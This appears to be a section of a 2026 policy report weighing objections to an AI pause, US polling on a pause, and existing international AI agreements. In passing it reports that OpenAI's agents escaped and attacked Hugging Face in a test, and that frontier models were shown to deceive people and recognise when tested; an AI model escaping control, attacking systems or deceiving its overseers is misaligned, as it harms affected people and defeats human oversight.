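People who oppose a pause disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is. Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, regards many of the worst risks as speculative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about losing control of AI, takes the risk of extinction seriously but argues against a long delay. If every country stops and can check that the rest have too, some objections to a pause lose their force while others become stronger.

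### Lives and wealth lost to delay

Castro argues in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Customers already spend heavily on existing AI. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). In science, AI agents made far more progress than two human researchers in a 2026 Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models. This was safety research, so a pause would also deny better assistants to the people trying to make AI safe.

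*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest version of the medical argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing is also risky, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

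(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be a third.

Waiting could make the operation safer, so Bostrom also works out the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). With an initial risk of 10%, the formula gives no delay if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and a delay of about 19 months if it halves the risk each year. With an initial risk of 50%, the delays are about nine years and four years respectively. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing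 for months or a few years before full deployment.

The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Measured in lives alone, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, even if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths on its first day. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

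In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison as a vague case for speed. Bostrom replied that his calculation was one component of a fuller moral view, and the paper says it does not support any particular policy.

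Pause advocates answer that people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that governments should pause advanced AI and pursue scientific breakthroughs with controllable tools. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did over 20 years. Dario Amodei has conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Opponents of a pause could reply that those promises depend on the next models, so delay would be harmful. It would help to know how many new treatments come from specialised systems and how many need frontier models. If most come from specialised systems, a pause would do much less harm than Castro fears.

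The economic cost also depends on how the pause works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts all its compute into safety research for seven and a half months, then resumes development while still doing more safety work than usual. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4% over five, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. These figures come from forecasters' judgements and depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If safety research achieves little, customers give up the same services for little protection. Customers would also lose these services in a worldwide pause.

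### The lead passes to whoever keeps going

David Sacks, an investor and Donald Trump's former AI adviser, says that even a testing agency would create queues and handicap the United States against China. He calls such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Castro says that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", so an American ban would give up the lead without removing the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks even a one-month delay in releasing American models could put US leadership at serious risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

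How much a month's delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Zuckerberg suggests that leads can be only weeks long. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and thinks its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. The release dates of comparable American and Chinese models give some evidence of the size of the lead, although companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

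Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This shows that China regulates AI, but labelling rules do little to slow training. A better reply is that most pause advocates agree with the objection, which is why they want an international agreement. According to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Those companies and countries may be hard to persuade. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

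If every country stopped and inspectors could confirm it, the objection that someone else would take the lead would apply only to cheating. Plan A's supporters argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that inspectors can see. This argument holds while the visible projects are still improving. Under a complete halt, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them, so a halt needs stricter checks than a slowdown. Bostrom adds that if governments exempted national security work, a pause might move AI development from companies to armed forces.

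### Who would hold the power

Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss. He wants to put superintelligence in everyone's hands so that no company or government can dominate the rest. He called access to superintelligence "the defining question of our age" in an article reported in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Sacks similarly thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow.

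Amodei answers that Anthropic supports exemptions for smaller companies and that the cost of compute concentrates power even without regulation. The design of the rules matters more than either man's intentions. A licensing system that let approved companies continue would protect the leaders, but a fixed limit on training compute would stop the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up to the limit. Sacks would be wrong about that kind of rule if companies below the limit gained customers after it took effect.

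Zuckerberg's alternative also has problems. He would give the US government advance knowledge of new capabilities and "potentially some period of advantage" in using them, as Social Media Today quotes him, so one government would still get the most powerful AI first. Meta is also publishing the weights of some models again, and nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. Pause advocates add that a race could concentrate power too. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty carries some risk of authoritarian rule but think the current course carries more.

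Some opponents also fear the authority that would enforce a worldwide pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes even a workable global pause because enforcing it could lead to permanent global tyranny. Bostrom lists the same danger, and also the risk that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban because no country is left where development can continue. Both problems get worse as a pause becomes more universal and better enforced.

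Supporters of Plan A reply that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so there would be no single world regulator. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades without governing the countries they visit. But MIRI's draft treaty would also track AI researchers and forbid some of them to publish, which goes well beyond counting chips. A pilot scheme could show how much of this inspectors need. If access to large data centres were enough, the risk of tyranny would be much smaller.

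### A jump when the pause ends

If governments stopped only the largest training runs, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers could use this stockpile, called an overhang, all at once when the pause ended. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn that this could make AI advance dangerously fast, and people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

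In Gan's example, developers take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts. If they first pause for 12 months, they resume with four times as much compute, which makes their research twice as fast. They then finish in about 11 months, so the year-long pause delays this AI by only about five months.

It is unclear whether a faster climb to stronger models is more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of running a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Climbing faster means fewer months with dangerous models running. In Gan's analysis, the early pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if safety researchers learned nothing during it. A pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk, because a more dangerous model would be running throughout. But Gan assumes that each step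 is equally dangerous however fast developers take it, which people who worry about an overhang dispute. Records of safety failures at companies that sped up or slowed down would help test this assumption.

Limits that continued after the pause could prevent the jump. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Regulators would have to enforce that lower share when companies were most eager to catch up.

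During a pause, better methods may accumulate more slowly than chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains in training efficiency from 2017 to 2023 to the adoption of the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow, so stopping large runs might slow apparent progress in methods too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the main limit on new methods, but acknowledges that this assumption would fail if AI's own research labour could drive progress. Researchers could track the danger by measuring each year how much capability a small, fixed amount of compute can produce.

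Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research as well as large training runs. This would prevent much of the overhang, which is one objection to a global pause, but it would also require more control over researchers and so make the fear of tyranny more serious.

### Attention to present harms

Some AI ethics researchers object to the reasons people give for a pause. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023) reported that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the 2023 letter for focusing on hypothetical threats while people were already misusing AI. In May 2026 Bender said that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). That month Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised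 Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat.

Companies can use the argument too. *Attention on existential risk from AI* records that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, warned in 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Bender and Clegg wanted very different regulation, so people who share this objection can still disagree about what to do instead of pausing.

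In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about human extinction, and reading the catastrophic headlines did not reduce that concern. This is good evidence about how the public reacts to news, but it does not show how governments divide limited legislative time and regulatory budgets. To settle the question, researchers would need to check whether work on fraud, bias and labour rights shrinks when governments take up catastrophic risk.

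Many groups that work on present harms now support stopping. In an appeal published by the Business and Human Rights Centre, a coalition cites surveillance and lost jobs as reasons for a moratorium on frontier AI. The ethicists' objection still applies to a narrow pause on training, because companies could keep selling the systems that cause those harms, whether one country paused or all of them did.

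### Countries with little AI industry

A pause might shut out poorer countries if it is designed elsewhere. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Turkey's president asked for a UN convention on AI. In July, delegates at a conference in Shanghai had warned that a fragmented system could isolate emerging markets and leave advanced computing in rich countries (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). These governments mostly want a share in AI and in writing its rules, and a country can want both without opposing a pause.

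Bostrom's moral version of the objection is that people who are poor or ill have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and more to gain, and many will die before a long pause ends. Policymakers who gave their interests extra weight would choose a shorter delay. But this assumes that the benefits would reach poor people soon after launch, and that they would accept a risk of death that nobody has asked them about. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that these countries have their own stake in how advanced AI turns out.

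A country can also lose access to AI models without a pause. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn reports that the British government then began studying how losing the best American models would harm the country. If Britain is vulnerable to a decision in Washington, poorer countries are too. A pause on training would leave today's models available and give countries that are behind some time to catch up.

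Whether a pause helped other countries would depend on its terms. MIRI's draft would give American and Chinese inspectors a say over AI research at a university in Kenya, and if Kenya had not joined, the university could not buy more AI chips. Pakistan's warning applies to such rules, and it would still apply if every country joined, as long as two countries held the vetoes. Pause advocates could respond by proposing that other countries get votes on the limits and guaranteed access to existing models.

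## Does the public want a pause?

Supporters and opponents of a pause both claim to speak for ordinary people. Mark Zuckerberg wants to put superintelligence in everyone's hands, while the Statement on Superintelligence opposes building it without "strong public buy-in". Pollsters have asked Americans about a pause several times, and about two-thirds usually favour one, but most of these polls offered no alternative. When one pollster added the option of mandatory safety standards, only about a fifth still chose a halt.

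### Polls that ask about a pause

Most of the recent figures come from three US polls. The polling company Verasight ran and paid for the survey reported in its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the news site Common Dreams.

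| Pollster and date | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until there is proof that it is safe | 64% in favour |
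| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% opposed |

The results fall within four points of each other even though the proposals differ a good deal, so people are probably reacting to the general idea of caution more than to the terms of any one pause. Voters who liked only one half of the Sanders–Casar bill also had to accept or reject both halves together. The idea appeals to voters in both parties, with 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supporting the bill in the Data for Progress poll.

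Small choices of wording matter too. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause but did not mention that other experts oppose it. About half of those in favour (36% of the whole sample) felt strongly. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked what it considered a somewhat more neutral question about pausing AI research. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral. YouGov's versions had found support of 58% to 61%. Neutral wording may therefore reduce support by seven to ten points, though different samples could explain some of the difference. In every version, supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one.

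For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several approaches to AI separately. The most popular was "slow, heavily regulated" development, with 73% support. Rules like those for medicines and rules like those for software also had more support than an immediate pause, which 64% supported. At least 37% must have supported both a pause and slow, heavily regulated development. A person could want a pause now and slow development later, but many people may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

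### Too fast, but not necessarily stop

Other pollsters ask about the speed of AI without proposing a policy. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed on 17–23 February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

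Between those two surveys, OpenAI's agents escaped and Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down. The surveys are not quite comparable, so we can't conclude from them that these events changed no one's mind. In Pew's survey, 16% of people said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's picked one of the three speeds.

The trend is clearer from a question that Pew has repeated in the same words. Pew Research Center (2026) finds that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in August 2023 and up from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. So most of the rise in worry came during ChatGPT's first months, and worry grew very little over the next three years, even as models became much more capable. The June survey came before the summer's security incidents.

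Estimates of how many people think AI is moving too fast also vary between pollsters. Bernie Sanders has cited a figure of 70% from Semafor and Gallup, but a Politico survey found 44%, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site.

People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. These answers fit pacing AI development better than halting it.

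Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many want it to protect American workers. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A pause on training new models would do little for a truck driver or clerk whom an existing system can already replace, so some supporters of a pause may be hoping for job protection it would not give them.

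### What people choose when there is an alternative

The most informative poll on this subject made people choose. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10–11 June 2026. It described three approaches and asked voters to choose between two at a time. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording.

- *No regulation*: AI systems face no requirements of their own, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
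- *A ban*: building systems more powerful than existing ones becomes illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.
- *Regulatory guardrails*: companies must meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control.

The institute calls the second option a ban, but it has a condition for ending and so is really a pause.

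| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points between the second and third questions, although the proposed ban was the same in both. At most 21% of voters can have chosen it both times. If everyone answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who preferred a ban to no regulation did not prefer it to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says support for the ban looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition.

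A person who mainly wanted binding safety rules could tell Verasight only that they supported or opposed a pause. Data for Progress gave voters the same choice about the bill. The 67% and 68% in support therefore include both people who want a halt more than anything else and people who would accept one if the only alternative were to carry on as now. The second group still matters politically, because these voters may be willing to back something stricter if Congress keeps failing to pass safety standards.

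The institute found the same pattern when it asked about local data centres. Voters would keep out a data centre operating with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%, but would allow one with guardrails by 47% to 38%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about new data centres without specifying any rules and let people stay neutral. Opposition was in between, at 49%, with 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

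The 21% figure also has problems, which make it limited evidence against a pause. The guardrails option offers voters both progress and protection against AI "evading human control", but no developer knows how to guarantee that protection. Someone who suspected that the guardrails would fail might well prefer the ban, and the pollster did not raise that possibility. The word "ban" may also have put off people who would have accepted a "pause". The ban would stop anything more powerful than today's models, which is much broader than a prohibition on superintelligence.

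The same voters answered very differently about smarter-than-human AI, with 82% agreeing that companies should hold off building it until they can demonstrate control and 8% disagreeing. That requirement is close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. People can consistently hold this view and still choose guardrails over a general ban, because they may expect guardrails to include such a demonstration.

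Bryson Gillette's survey supports this reading. Respondents chose from a range of positions on superhuman AI, from never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible. About 30% said never, roughly another third said only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. This is better evidence than answers to a yes-or-no question because respondents could choose a position between the extremes. It suggests that a conditional prohibition on superintelligence has a solid base of support among Americans, while stopping all frontier progress is mostly a fallback.

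But that distinction is not clean. In the same survey, 17% said "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that match skilled professionals, should never be developed, and 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety. Together, 57% wanted to hold back systems much less powerful than superintelligence, nearly three times the share who chose the AI Policy Institute's ban. Respondents had first read a description of AI that could run corporate strategies and write critical software by itself, and had been told that critics warn of significant risks. They may therefore have pictured something more alarming than the institute's voters did when they read "more powerful than those currently in existence".

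### Support for international rules

Most Americans favor caution on AI, but they might not want to bind their own companies to an agreement with other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% of voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, 26% opposed it and 19% were unsure. They had first read arguments on both sides, including the warning that China might carry on without restrictions.

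Support looks much weaker in a Fox News poll from the previous month. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, by contrast, Republicans backed shared standards by 49% to 33%. Acting independently sounds more attractive than opposing cooperation, and almost all of Fox's respondents chose one of the two options. International rules, like a pause, lose much of their lead when a poll offers people an alternative to support.

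Neither question was about an agreement with China. The supporting argument the AI Policy Institute showed voters was about coordinating "with allies". In the same poll, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. A voter can want both export controls and a treaty, as many Americans did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But a pause would need China to take part, and these polls do not measure whether Americans would accept limits on their own companies in return.

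Americans seem willing to trust international bodies with oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for RAND, an American research organisation, asking whom they would trust to manage the most powerful AI. The options were the US government, another country's government, a company, a public-private partnership, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership, although they had rated US dominance in AI as very important and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance.

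That result is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but with six options, one can come first with much less than half the vote, and people who wanted domestic control had to split their support among several of them. Some of the support for the top option may also come from distrust of the alternatives at home. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither major party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations also came first, with national regulators very close behind and AI companies fourth.

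Public opinion is clearer on one specific red line, lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and found that majorities in both parties supported an international treaty banning them. This is weak evidence about support for a pause, since countries could ban such weapons while training frontier models at full speed.

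These pollsters asked about pauses that would end with stronger regulations, proof of safety or a new federal regulator, conditions the United States could meet without another country's consent. None asked whether AI development should wait until countries agree on a global ethical framework. Someone willing to wait two years for Congress to act might not be willing to wait twenty for the United Nations, so majority support for the pauses in these polls doesn't establish majority support for a pause that lasts until countries agree.

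Finding out whether the public wants a pause would not be hard. A pollster could ask people to choose between continuing AI development under national laws, continuing while countries negotiate, and stopping until countries agree, then ask how long a stop they would accept. A choice experiment could go further by showing each person pairs of possible agreements that differed at random in length, cost, inspections and members, and asking which was better. From thousands of these choices, researchers could estimate, for example, how much support an agreement would gain if China joined or lose for each extra year of delay.

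### Opinion outside the United States

All the pause polls above are American, and people elsewhere may feel differently about AI. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index drew on an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in China and Indonesia are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. And someone who likes AI products such as translation apps may not want a company to build superintelligence. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that Chinese citizens share American worries.

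Citizens' assemblies could measure what people think after they have had time to learn and argue, which polls miss. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI policy in the European Union. The panel covered AI in general, so its work is not a verdict on a pause. An assembly on a pause would need to hear from both people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and people who expect it to cure diseases. For its conclusion to be global, its members would have to come from many countries.

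### How much weight the polls can bear

Campaigners paid for some of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute had been calling for a pause for more than two years when it released its survey, in the same week as the Statement on Superintelligence. In *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, the AI Policy Institute describes its core mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. The institute's finding that voters prefer standards to both a ban and no regulation suits that mission well.

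Sponsors can influence a poll's result through the options they offer and the figures they put in the headline, even if every question is honest. But independent polls also find that the public wants more regulation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Fox News, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate demand for regulation, found that 80% of voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Independent pollsters have tested support for a pause much less.

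Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, especially if they have not thought about the subject. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI. One was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", which is hard to disagree with when no drawbacks are mentioned. When the institute instead asked voters to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 62% chose government-led standards. The questions cover different policies, so agreement bias cannot explain the whole difference, but the forced choices deserve more trust.

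Bryson Gillette's results show a stranger sign of the same bias. The firm tested people's knowledge of current AI and sorted them into three groups by score. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach in the lowest-scoring group, yet that group was also among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Some of its members may have wanted both, but they more likely agreed with most of what they read.

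Low knowledge does not explain public concern, however. People with the highest scores were the most cautious about superhuman AI, and 72% of them would never develop it or would wait for proof of safety, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. They were also more likely to call the risk of extinction a good reason not to develop such systems (79% against 48%). But they did not rank an immediate pause among their three favourite approaches, and preferred regulation like that for medicines. Similarly, people surveyed by the Program for Public Consultation found the argument that regulation could harm innovation persuasive, but still favoured all five domestic AI rules it put to them.

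How pollsters recruit people also affects how reliable their results are. AP-NORC draws on a randomly selected panel, and Fox News samples from a national list of voters. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people join by choice. It weights the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as being unusually comfortable online. The institute's stated margin of error, 4.2 points, covers only random variation and is about what a perfectly random sample of 545 people would give.

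Such errors are far too small to explain a 42-point fall in support for a ban. Smaller patterns are less reliable, as the results on age show. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the conflict could come from the wording or from the panels. A campaigner who used only one of these polls to decide whether to focus on winning over younger or older people could easily pick the wrong group.

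The polls also do not show how much people would give up for a pause. In the Fox News poll, 77% of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but they did not have to rank it against housing costs or healthcare. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities. A legislator wants to know how many voters would change their vote over a pause, or would still support one if it raised prices or delayed a treatment they were waiting for.

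Loosely held opinions can also change fast. In a discussion published by The Argument, a US magazine that runs its own polls, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue to abortion. The public already opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, but until the Supreme Court did it, polls gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

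## What existing international agreements already provide

Governments have been agreeing on texts about AI since 2019, so countries negotiating shared rules during a pause could build on existing agreements. Nearly every country has accepted a set of ethical principles, and 20 states and the EU have signed a treaty. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, and government leaders have issued declarations at a series of summits. But almost all of this is non-binding, and none of it legally requires a company to stop or delay training a model.

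### The UNESCO and OECD principles

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation has the widest support. It sets out ten principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight, and eleven policy areas in which states should apply them. For example, it calls on governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems and ensure that people harmed by AI have a remedy. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not normally leave life-and-death decisions to it. The Recommendation also calls on states not to give AI systems legal personality, and Pope Leo made the same request five years later.

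The Recommendation is not legally binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to put it before the competent national authorities within about a year and later report on what it has done. A government could do both without changing any laws. UNESCO also helps countries assess how ready they are to apply the principles, but its staff cannot inspect companies or penalise states.

Negotiators finished UNESCO's Recommendation a year before ChatGPT came out, and it sets no rules for large training runs or for models that escape human control. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then gave notice that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

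The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. More than 40 governments now adhere to them, including the United States. China does not, but it belongs to the G20 group of large economies, which endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's within weeks of their adoption. The OECD text has five principles for the people who build and use AI, which largely overlap with UNESCO's, and five policy recommendations for governments. Its members revised it in 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This provision is close to the "off switch" that Americans overwhelmingly favour in polls, but it applies only "as appropriate".

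Nobody can enforce the OECD principles either. The OECD tracks and reports on national AI policies, so a government that ignores the principles risks little more than comparing poorly with others. The principles have still influenced binding law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words, which spared their drafters a long argument over the definition.

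### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention would turn some of these principles into legal duties. Its parties must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce AI's risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and set up independent domestic oversight.

For private companies, however, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU relies on its AI Act. A frontier developer could therefore face quite different rules in two countries that had ratified the same treaty.

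The exemptions matter more for a pause. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although other international law still covers those activities. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So if a company trained a model far more powerful than any in existence, the convention would generally not apply until the model was available for use.

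The exception for testing might have covered the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government that wanted to supervise dangerous tests could argue that it should check the test environment in advance because such an attack threatens people's privacy. But no court has interpreted the exception, and a government that preferred not to supervise its developers could read it narrowly.

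Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This gives campaigners a legal basis for demanding that a government consider such a measure. However, the article covers uses of AI, not the development of more capable systems, and a government that considers a moratorium and rejects it has met its obligation.

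Parties will report to a joint conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

The convention is not in force because only the EU had ratified it by late October, a ratification the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. Most of the ratifications still needed must come from the Council's member states. Fifteen of them have signed, none of which are in the EU, because EU countries have left the matter to the EU itself. The remaining ratifications will therefore probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland and Britain. China has not signed.

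### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that António Guterres called "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI" in a speech reprinted as UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*. The compact led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel in 2025 to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss it.

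The panel has 40 experts from all regions, and Guterres announced their appointment at the New Delhi summit, according to the United Nations in India. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. They review existing research and are not supposed to prescribe policy. They have no right to examine a company's unreleased models.

*From AI to ‘killer robots’* (Johnson) reports that in June 2026 the panel warned that AI might cause catastrophic damage, either by acting on its own or through misuse. The panel also found that AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in Geneva that tests had shown that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that after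 the attack on Hugging Face, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

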